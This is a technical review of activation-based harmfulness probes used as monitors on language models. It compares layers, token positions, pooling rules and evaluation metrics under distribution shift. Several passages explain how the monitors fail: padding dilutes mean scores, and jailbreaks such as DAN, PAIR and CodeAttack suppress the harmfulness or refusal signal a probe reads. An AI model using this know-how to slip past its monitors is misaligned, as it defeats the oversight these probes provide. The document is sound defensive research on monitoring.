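# How layer, token position and pooling affect harmfulness probes under distribution shift

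## What a harmfulness probe reads and the choices its designer makes

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether a prompt or a whole exchange is harmful. Developers use these probes as monitors, where a high score can block a request or send it to a slower check that needs more resources. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compute saving of about six orders of magnitude over monitors of similar accuracy that run a separate medium-sized language model.

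The designer of a probe chooses which layer or layers of the model to take activations from, which tokens to use, and how to combine many tokens into one score. These choices hardly seem to matter on text that resembles the training data, because nearly every design scores close to perfect. The scores differ when the text comes from a new dataset, contains misspellings, is written in another language or a cipher, or uses an unfamiliar style of attack.

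### The token-by-layer grid

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to every vector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

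where h(t, l) is the vector for token t after layer l. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small neural network) transforms the vector at that one token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

A model's activations on a prompt form a grid with one vector for each token at each layer, and most probes use a tiny part of it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many probe studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and vectors twice as long.

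The attention term for a token draws only on that token and the ones before it, because the model has to predict each next token from the text so far. In the harmless question "how to kill the lights in my room?", an example from Zhao and colleagues, the activation at "kill" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention lights or a neighbour, while the activation at "room" can reflect the entire question.

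The last token may not always be enough, because its activation vector has a fixed size however long the text is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on models that make forecasts, argues that each activation holds earlier context in a compressed and filtered form, so combining many positions can recover signal that no single position retains.

### Scoring one cell

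The simplest probe is linear. It scores an activation x as

s = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights as long as x, w·x means "multiply the matching entries and add up the products", and b is a constant. With a toy activation of three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. Many designs then apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1; here it gives 0.82. *NeuroBreak* (2025) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the classifiers that guard some of Anthropic's Claude models, both treat this number as a probability of harm. The monitor raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold.

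Training a probe means finding w and b while leaving the language model unchanged. The usual method adjusts them until the sigmoid outputs match the labels on a set of harmful and benign examples. A quicker method sets w to the average harmful activation minus the average benign one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used this method with only 100 examples of each class. In both methods, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Anything that pushes an activation along w raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

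### Layer

Early layers mostly represent individual words, and later layers represent more of a passage's meaning. *NeuroBreak* trained a separate probe at each layer and got 76% accuracy in the shallow layers and a peak of 93% in later ones. McKenzie and colleagues, however, compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation) and found that accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly fell. They chose layer 31 of 80.

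Other teams probe at different depths. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) also uses a layer numbered 31, but in Llama-3.1-8B that is the final layer. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without the model's total number of layers. Stated depths and layer numbers can also disagree. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes its layers as about two-thirds of the way up, yet lists layer 31 for the same Llama model.

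A multi-layer probe uses several layers at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* concatenates the activations of all layers at a token into one long vector. Since the probe is linear, its score is the sum of one score per layer, plus b, and training determines how much each layer contributes.

Within a layer, a probe can read either the residual stream or only the attention output that is added to it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B. Mean accuracy on in-distribution test data was nearly the same, at 0.90 for attention output and 0.89 for the residual stream, but on out-of-distribution data it was 0.65 and 0.60. Both probes lost far more accuracy from the change of data than the difference between them. Still, a designer who checked only the in-distribution test set would have had no reason to prefer either one. Choosing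 a layer carries the same risk, since designers usually do it on data from the same sources as the training set.

### Position

Chat software wraps a user's message in a template before the model processes it. A marker before the message opens the user's turn, and one or more markers after it close that turn and start the model's. A single-position probe, which uses the activation of only one token, has two natural places to read from. The last content token is the final token of the user's own text. The end-of-turn position is the template token after that text, where the model is about to begin its answer. By either position the model has received the whole message, so both activations can carry information about all of it.

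The last content token is whatever the user's message ends with, such as a noun, a question mark or a typo, while the template token is always the same. This difference matters for typing errors. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) cites earlier research in which probing consistently at the same token position improved performance.

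The alternative is to use all the tokens. A probe that monitors the model's answer as well as the prompt almost has to do this, because the answer has no last token until it is finished, and by then the user has read it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore computes a score at every token as the model writes.

### Pooling

Pooling is any rule that turns the activations or scores of many tokens into one vector or score. Write s(t) for the score of token t, and T for the number of tokens. The main rules are:

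| Rule | Formula for the final score |
|---|---|
| Mean | [s(1) + … + s(T)] / T |
| Maximum | the largest of s(1), …, s(T) |
| Attention | Σ a(t) · (v·x(t)), with weights a(t) = exp(q·x(t)) / Σ exp(q·x(u)), the second sum running over all tokens u |
| Exponential moving average | the largest E(t), where E(0) = 0 and E(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·E(t−1) |
| Rolling mean | the largest value of [s(i) + … + s(i+k−1)] / k over all starting points i |

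Attention pooling uses two trained vectors, q and v. For each token, q determines the weight and v gives a score for how harmful the token looks. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the token scores. Despite its name, attention pooling is separate from the attention inside the language model and is a much smaller calculation.

The exponential moving average keeps a running score that moves part of the way towards each new token's score, and α sets how far. Cunningham and colleagues use α = 0.5 and apply the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging, so no token can contribute more than 1, however extreme its raw score. Kramár and colleagues use the moving average as a baseline but average the raw scores.

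Rolling-mean pooling averages token scores within a moving window of k tokens and keeps the highest average. There is no standard width. McKenzie and colleagues use 40 tokens, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses 16 in training, and Kramár and colleagues use 10 by default, with attention weights inside the window. Kramár and colleagues also test MultiMax, which adds up several maxima, each from its own learned score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains with windows but switches to an exponential moving average in use, because that requires storing only one number between tokens, while a window requires the last 16.

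Does it matter whether the pooling comes before or after the probe? For the mean it does not. Averaging the activations and scoring the result gives

w·[(x(1) + … + x(T)) / T] + b = [s(1) + … + s(T)] / T

which is the average of the token scores. So Cunningham and colleagues, who average activations first and keep one vector per training prompt, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores each token first and so can display a heat map over the text, use the same rule. (A sigmoid or a small neural network between the two steps would break the equality.)

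The order of pooling and scoring matters a great deal for the maximum, and the literature uses "max pooling" for both orders. One version scores each token and takes the largest score. The other takes the largest value of each activation coordinate across all tokens and scores the resulting vector. Llorente-Saguer pools this second way, and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) offers it as an option, over the tokens of each layer and then over the layers. Suppose two tokens have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), with b = 0. The second version combines them into (4, 4), which is not the activation of either token. With weights (1, 1), each token scores 4, but the combined vector scores 8. With weights (1, −1), the tokens score 4 and −4, so the largest token score is 4, but the combined vector scores 0. A result about one version is therefore little evidence about the other. From here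 on, maximum pooling means the largest token score unless the text says otherwise.

### What dilution and stray tokens do to a score

This example compares three prompts. The first is a harmful prompt of ten tokens, in which three neighbouring tokens score 6, 6 and 3 and the rest score 0. The second adds 90 tokens of innocent text to the first, all scoring 0. The third is a benign prompt of ten tokens, in which one stray token scores 6 and the rest score 0. The attention row below uses q = v = w and b = 0, so a token's weight grows with its own score.

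| Rule | Harmful, 10 tokens | Harmful, 100 tokens | Benign, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best three-token window | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Attention, q = v = w | 5.88 | 5.30 | 5.87 |

The mean falls sharply as the prompt grows. At 100 tokens the harmful prompt scores below the benign one, so any threshold that flags the harmful prompt also flags the benign one. Padding doesn't affect the maximum, but the stray token gets the same score of 6 as the harmful passage. A rule that keeps a short harmful passage detectable in a long text therefore also lets a single misread token cause a false positive.

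Windows do better here, partly because the three high tokens are adjacent. If they were scattered through the prompt, the best three-token window would score 2, the same as the stray token. A window can also be too wide. With a 16-token window, the 100-token harmful prompt scores 15/16, or about 0.94, and a benign prompt of that length with a lone 6 scores about 0.38, so the order is still right but the margin is small. Attention pooling with these weights behaves almost like the maximum on shorter prompts, but its score also falls as prompts get very long. At 100,000 tokens the harmful prompt would score about 0.05, because the small weights on so many other tokens add up. Training can find better weights than these, but only from the examples it gets.

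Both failures occur in practice. McKenzie and colleagues used handwritten prompts to test their attention probe, which looks for "high-stakes" conversations, a wider category than harmful ones. The probe flagged a message from a user who had left by the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was wrong, but not when the word "emergency" was deleted. It also scored a request for instructions on harassing people in the street lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. Cunningham and colleagues found that the dangerous part of a long prompt can be such a small share of the text that a mean probe misses it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error. It traces false alarms on ordinary biological and chemical discussion to pooling rules that let a few high-scoring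 tokens dominate, and instead averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so that more than one stretch of text has to score highly.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Test data is in-distribution when it comes from the same sources as the training data. Distribution shift occurs when the probe is applied to a different kind of data than it was trained on.

Even a shift to a new dataset of harmful and benign prompts, in the same language and ordinary spelling, can be hard for a probe, because datasets contain accidental clues. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end with a full stop, while the benign prompts in Alpaca typically do not. A classifier that used only final punctuation would separate the two almost perfectly and be useless on other datasets. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before extracting activations; otherwise,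 a probe at the last content token would have read the activation at the full stop. The standard defence is leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. David and Fomin do this across 13 benchmarks.

Misspelling shift adds typing errors to a request without changing its meaning. David and colleagues study errors such as hitting a neighbouring key, dropping a space or changing a punctuation mark, and they distinguish errors clustered near the token the probe uses from errors spread over the whole message. Language shift translates the request into a language absent from the probe's training data. Encoding shift rewrites the request's characters, for example with a cipher. Both translation and encoding can replace nearly every token while keeping the request the same.

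Attack-style shift covers jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues test three kinds: a string of optimised tokens added at the end, a persuasive rewording, and a ready-made template with the request inserted. Kramár and colleagues test conversations that turn malicious only after several turns. They also test the effect of length by training on short prompts and testing on very long ones, with long benign prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens. The 90 extra tokens in the worked example are a much smaller change in length.

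### Two ways to measure a probe

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one. To compute it, compare every harmful example with every benign one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful example scores higher) / (number of harmful examples × number of benign examples)

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold enters into it.

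A monitor in use does need a threshold, and most of its traffic is benign. TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of harmful inputs caught when the threshold lets 1% of benign inputs be flagged. The two numbers can come apart badly. Here are two invented probes, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, with the groups in order of score:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
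|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 94 harmful | 40 harmful |
| Next | 100 benign | 8 benign |
| Next | 6 harmful | 60 harmful |
| Lowest scores | none | 92 benign |
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 94% | 40% |

A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold just below the highest-scoring benign prompt. Probe A scores 94 harmful prompts above the threshold, and probe B scores 40. Probe B still has the higher AUROC, because its other 60 harmful prompts score below only eight benign prompts.

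Real probes can also combine a high AUROC with a much lower true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of fitting a direction, with mean AUROC of 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962 over 12 models. Their TPR at 1% FPR differed more, at 0.797, 0.706 and 0.607. In the same tests, a dedicated safety classifier with nine billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91 AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, and the best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR.

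How strict the threshold should be depends on what happens after a flag. One percent is lenient if a flag means refusing the user. By comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its full system flagged 0.05% of production queries in a month-long trial. The probe in that system can use a looser threshold, which about 5.5% of traffic crossed, because crossing it only sends the exchange to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

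TPR at 1% FPR can be noisy. In the invented table, a single benign prompt sets the threshold, so another sample of 100 could move it a long way. Cunningham and colleagues consider the rate at any single threshold too noisy and prefer a version of AUROC that puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10% in their case, to give more weight to low false positive rates.

The other weakness is that researchers often set the 1% threshold on the benign half of the test data, as He and colleagues do, so the threshold is fitted to data the probe is not supposed to have seen. A deployed probe uses a threshold set in advance. Kramár and colleagues come closer to this by setting theirs on separate validation data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that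 its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set.

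## Measurements of what different positions and layers encode

A probe can detect harm only if the activations it uses carry that information, so researchers can compare positions and layers by examining the activations directly. They check which prompts have similar activations, change activations to see how the model's answer changes, and compare the directions that separate harmful from benign prompts across positions and layers.

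### Harmfulness at the last content token, refusal at the end of the turn

Zhao and colleagues compared the last content token with the end-of-turn position in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Deleting the template tokens that follow the user's text reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from AdvBench from 100% to 85% for Llama-2, from 96% to 59% for Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The requests had not changed, so refusal seems to depend partly on what the models compute while processing the template.

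Ordinary prompts can't show which position represents harmfulness and which represents refusal, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most benign ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that a model answered, and benign requests that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At each layer they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre, H, and those of answered benign prompts to get another, B. They then scored the activation x of each exceptional prompt as

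s = cos(x, H) − cos(x, B)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s means that the activation is closer to those of refused harmful prompts.

At the last content token, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly got positive scores and benign requests that it had refused mostly got negative ones, so prompts were grouped by harmfulness regardless of the model's response. At the end-of-turn position the signs were reversed, so prompts were grouped by response. This grouping appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. The team also tested two earlier content tokens and the template tokens before the end-of-turn position, but only the last content token grouped both kinds of request by harmfulness in all three models.

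Grouping alone doesn't show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Their harmfulness direction is the average activation of harmful prompts minus that of harmless prompts at the last content token. Their refusal direction is the average activation of refused prompts minus that of accepted prompts at the end-of-turn position. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of benign prompts, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them.

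Both directions cause refusals, so the team needed a further test to tell them apart. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. A model that treats the request as harmful should now give the agreeable answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to benign requests changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The comparison is weaker because the team also added the two directions at different positions. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the instruction.

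The separation between the two signals also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extracted a harmfulness direction at the last content token and a refusal direction at the template in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the cosine between them at every layer. It peaked around layer 12 and then dropped through layers 20 to 28 of 32. A designer who uses a middle layer may therefore find that the two positions give similar probes, while in later layers the choice of position matters more. (The harm signal itself can keep growing with depth: *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average projection of harmful prompts on a harm direction rises from layer 8 to layer 32.)

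### Why the two positions should fail on different prompts

A probe trained at the end-of-turn position on ordinary harmful and benign prompts can be accurate by detecting refusal, because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful ones. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal would then lower the probe's score just when the model is about to comply, and a benign prompt that the model wrongly refuses would raise it. A probe at the last content token should be less affected by both problems, but more affected by rewording that makes the request look harmless.

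Measurements on jailbreaks partly support this. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised suffixes and ready-made jailbreak templates generally turned the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. Chua and colleagues measured successful attacks at layer 27. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, which rewrites the request in other words, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both and left the prompts close to benign ones, so a probe at either position would probably miss it. The PAIR result is also hard to reconcile with any simple account of the refusal direction, because those prompts activated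 it and the model complied anyway.

Counting refusals would not have revealed these differences. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates don't show whether an altered prompt damages the model's representation of harm or only how the model later uses that representation.

Chua and colleagues also examined the model's answers, where both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. This favours probes that keep scoring as the model writes its answer, although by then the model has already begun to comply.

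Even within the template, the exact token can matter. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score token by token in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The score fell abruptly over the last few template tokens before the answer in poorly aligned models, but fell little or not at all in well-aligned ones. A probe that reads a few tokens earlier could get a very different score on the same prompt.

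These jailbreak measurements use a few trained models, and another training run might give a different pattern. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained safety behaviour into small models with the same pretraining data. Two copies of one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation was 0.811 when the random seed for pretraining differed. They measured the models' answers, not their activations, but if the prompts that break a model vary between runs, the signals those prompts suppress may vary too.

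### Weak points of the last content token

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction at the last content token in Qwen2 varies by risk category. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. In the test with the appended question, subtracting the hate, harassment and violence direction changed the model's answer to "No" on all prompts in that category. Subtracting the political campaigning direction did so on 32% of them. A probe trained on a few categories may therefore miss others.

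Their own detector, Latent Guard, had this problem. It averages s over all layers at the last content token and flags any prompt with a positive result. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of the sexual content, but it caught 94.1% after the team added about 50 examples from the category being tested. The Llama-2 version caught 82.3% without extra examples, and the team suggests this is because its harmfulness directions are more alike across categories. It may also flag more prompts in general, since it correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages.

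The full stops that end AdvBench prompts are another possible problem, because Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both use those prompts as harmful examples. Unless the researcher removes the full stops, a "harmfulness" direction could partly represent punctuation. Punctuation is a poor explanation for the steering results, though, since it should not make a model say that a benign request could cause harm.

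However, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness scores at this position barely moved when they fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, even though the models began to comply with new harmful requests.

### Four ways to extract a direction

Llorente-Saguer tests whether the choice of tokens changes a probe's direction when the prompts and layer stay the same. The study combines each of two pooling rules, last token and maximum pooling, with each of two text formats, the raw prompt and the prompt in its chat template. Maximum pooling here means taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, not the largest token score.

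The last token is the end-of-turn position in a templated prompt, but in a raw prompt it is the final word, because Llorente-Saguer strips the punctuation. The raw-prompt position is close to the last content token that Zhao and colleagues used, except that they left the prompt inside its template.

All four extraction protocols use the same data. The study fits each direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign prompts from Alpaca, and chooses a layer using 50 more from each. The evaluation adds prompts from three datasets not used for fitting: HarmBench and JailbreakBench for harmful requests, and XSTest for benign requests that sound harmful. The full study covers 12 models, but the protocol comparison uses four instruction-tuned models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, because base models have no chat template.

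Besides the difference between averages, Llorente-Saguer fits a direction by maximising a smooth version of AUROC:

U(w) = average of σ(w·(x⁺ − x⁻)) over all pairs of a harmful activation x⁺ and a benign activation x⁻

Each pair contributes 0 or 1 to AUROC, and the sigmoid σ smooths the jump between these values so that an optimiser can improve w in small steps. With maximum pooling of raw text, the optimised direction was on average only 9° from the mean-difference direction it started from.

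### What an angle of 73° means

On the same templated prompts and at the same layer, the directions from maximum pooling and from the last token were on average 73° apart (a cosine of about 0.29). The angle ranged from 63° in Gemma-3-1B to 78° in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The study's mean-difference directions were on average 88° from a random direction, so the two pooling rules give directions that are mostly different but still related.

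The 73° figure is the angle between an optimised direction for maximum pooling and a mean-difference direction for the last token, so some of the gap could come from the difference in fitting method. Another measurement in the study suggests that little of it does. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the maximum-pooled activations, the difference between the harmful and benign averages kept 89% to 98% of its length. That fraction is the sine of the angle between the two mean-difference directions, so the angle is about 63° to 79°.

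Despite the angle, each direction worked on the other's activations. The maximum-pooling direction scored an AUROC of 0.966 to 0.996 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction scored 0.906 to 0.985 on maximum-pooled ones. On average, these scores were 0.007 and 0.051 lower, respectively, than each direction's score on its own activations.

Two directions at such a wide angle can both separate the classes because AUROC depends on the gap between the average harmful and benign scores relative to how much scores vary within each class. Suppose the two averages are 10 units apart along w, and scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The AUROC is then about 0.99. Along a direction at 73° to w, the gap is only 2.9. If the standard deviation there were also 3, the AUROC would be about 0.75, but if it is 1, the AUROC is about 0.98. With around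 a thousand or more coordinates, there can be many directions along which the gap is small but the variation within each class is even smaller.

A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found *the* harm direction in a model. Llorente-Saguer draws the same conclusion and leaves open whether the two protocols capture one feature in different ways or two separate features.

### Removing a direction and fitting again

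The study also tests what remains after a direction is gone. For a direction w of length 1, it replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (x·w)w

which sets the score along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w untouched. It then fits a new direction on what is left. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from maximum-pooled activations and fitted again, AUROC changed by between −0.010 and +0.020. Removing it from last-token activations cut AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40. A probe that uses maximum pooling evidently doesn't need the direction that a last-token probe relies on most. This follows fairly directly from the wide angle, since most of the gap between the averages remains after the removal.

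In a related test, Llorente-Saguer removed each protocol's own mean-difference direction and refit. With maximum pooling of raw text, the refit reached a mean AUROC of 0.598, and two of the four models were near chance. With the last token of templated text, the mean was 0.780. The size of the last-token drop is uncertain because two analyses in the study give different values for what appears to be the same refit (0.813 and 0.601 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.788 and 0.729 for Gemma-3-1B). Llorente-Saguer interprets the drops as evidence that each protocol concentrates the harm signal along one direction.

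That interpretation seems too strong, because much of the drop follows from the algebra. Removing the mean-difference direction makes the two classes' averages equal in every remaining direction on the fitting data. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, each useful on its own, and harmful prompts average (1, 1) while benign prompts average (0, 0). The mean-difference direction is the diagonal, and removing it leaves only the difference between the coordinates, which averages zero for both classes. The test then fails to find a signal, even though the signal was spread over both coordinates. Any AUROC above 0.5 after the removal must come from differences in the shape of the two classes or between the fitting and evaluation data.

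### The best layer depends on the pooling

Llorente-Saguer chose a layer separately for each protocol, as the one with the highest AUROC on the 100 validation prompts:

| Model (number of layers) | Maximum, raw | Maximum, template | Last token, raw | Last token, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (24) | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (24) | 22 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
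| Gemma-3-1B (26) | 19 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

With templated text, the best layer for probing Qwen2.5 is layer 20 with maximum pooling and layer 12 with the last token. In Llama-3.2, the best layer is earlier with maximum pooling (layer 7) than with the last token (layer 11), and in the other two models it is the same for both. These results show no general rule, such as using a later layer for pooled probes. Adding the template also changes the best layer for the last token in Llama-3.2, from layer 6 to layer 11.

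Using the wrong layer lowered the score considerably in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama-3.2. In Qwen2.5, maximum pooling of templated text scored 0.982 at layer 20, the layer selected for it, and 0.929 at layer 12, the best layer for the last token. In Llama-3.2, the same swap raised the score slightly, from 0.992 at layer 7 to 0.997 at layer 11. So many layers score near the maximum that 100 validation prompts from familiar sources can't reliably rank them.

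Profiles across all layers show the same contrast between models. With maximum pooling of raw text, linear probes in Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 passed an AUROC of 0.92 in early layers and stayed high. In Qwen2.5, their AUROC fell below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, which Llorente-Saguer calls a "valley". The valley appeared in the base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of the model (abliteration edits the weights to remove the refusal direction). A probe that scores an activation's angle and ignores its length stayed above 0.95 throughout. This suggests that the activations still encoded harmfulness, but that variation in their length interfered with the ordinary linear score.

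The depth of the valley is doubtful, though, because another analysis in the same study gives 0.968 for the instruction-tuned model at layer 12, with the same pooling and raw text. Still, copying the choice of a middle layer from one of the other families would be risky for Qwen2.5.

### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

The protocols look nearly identical by AUROC and quite different at a strict threshold. These are the true positive rates of the optimised directions at a 1% false positive rate:

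| Model | Last token, template | Maximum, raw | Last token, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.858 | 0.794 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.919 | 0.766 | 0.717 |
| Mean | 0.908 | 0.813 | 0.693 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.972 |

The clearest result is that the template raised the mean detection rate of last-token probes by 0.215, with a gain in every model. The templated last token also did better than maximum pooling, but this is harder to interpret because both the pooling and the template changed. When both methods used templated text, maximum pooling had a mean AUROC of 0.990, almost the same as the last token, but Llorente-Saguer doesn't report its true positive rate. The individual rates are also noisy, because the seven or eight highest-scoring of the 750 benign prompts set the threshold. For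 Qwen2.5 under maximum pooling, the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 0.89.

The template likely helps so much in part because its final token never varies. That token is also where Zhao and colleagues found refusal encoded. If the extra accuracy comes from refusal, it could disappear under a jailbreak. Abliterated models would be a good way to check, but Llorente-Saguer tested them only with maximum pooling of raw text. In those tests, the AUROC of the optimised direction differed from that of the instruction-tuned versions by at most 0.007 in the per-model results. Maximum pooling therefore doesn't seem to depend on refusal, although the detection rate in Qwen2.5 still fell from 0.834 to 0.718.

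These measurements show that a linear probe can read information about harm from the activations, but not that a direction fitted on one kind of text keeps working on another. Llorente-Saguer used clean, single-turn English prompts and lists optimised suffixes, longer conversations and other languages as untested. The four models in the protocol comparison are also far smaller than most deployed ones, although the study found similar AUROC for maximum pooling in Qwen3.5 models of up to nine billion parameters.

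Instruction tuning rotated Gemma-3's harm direction by 73°, the same angle as between the two pooling rules. Directions fitted separately on the base and instruction-tuned versions each reached an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher. But when Llorente-Saguer applied the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model, with the text unchanged, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922 and the true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 0.751 to 0.175.

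## Tests on datasets left out of training

Researchers check whether a probe still works on new text by training it on some datasets and testing it on others. Accuracy usually falls a lot. The size of the drop depends heavily on which dataset they leave out, often more than on the layer, token position or pooling rule.

### How leave-one-dataset-out works

The usual test is cross-validation. The researcher mixes the prompts from all datasets and splits them at random, often into five parts, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data.

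Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation never splits a dataset between training and testing. In one round, called a fold, researchers might set aside HarmBench, train a probe on all the other datasets and then score every HarmBench prompt. In the next round, they put HarmBench back, set aside another dataset and train a new probe from scratch. With 17 datasets, this produces 17 probes and 17 results.

The two tests differ because a probe can succeed in cross-validation by recognising where a prompt comes from. For example, the full stops at the end of AdvBench prompts can identify their source. To test how much of this information the activations hold, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier to name which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. Using activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with under 6% for guessing.

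Cross-validation also cannot reliably rank designs that all score near 1.0. Fomin's probes on four models had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999. Qwen-3.5-2B scored 0.998 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.996, but on held-out datasets Qwen fell to 0.829 and Llama to 0.912. A lead of a few thousandths between two layers or two pooling rules is no more reliable, since it may only reflect which one better captures accidental clues in the datasets.

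A weakness of leave-one-dataset-out testing is that a close relative of the held-out dataset can stay in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Those copies stay in the training set when only one dataset is left out, so the held-out accuracy on benign prompts is probably a little too high, although Fomin treats the duplication as a leak that leave-one-dataset-out removes.

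### Probes trained on two datasets

Probes with the least varied training data fail worst. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one benign dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 prompts from each. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and used the last token at the last layer. They tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

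On unseen prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model. On HarmBench and AdvBench, it was 56 to 99 points lower, and one Gemma probe classified no HarmBench prompts as harmful. On Dolly, a benign dataset, accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points, so the probes failed mainly by misclassifying harmful prompts as benign. (The paper describes the overall drop as 15 to 99 points, but the smallest in its results is 4.2.) All these figures use a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the harmful prompts still scored higher than the benign ones.

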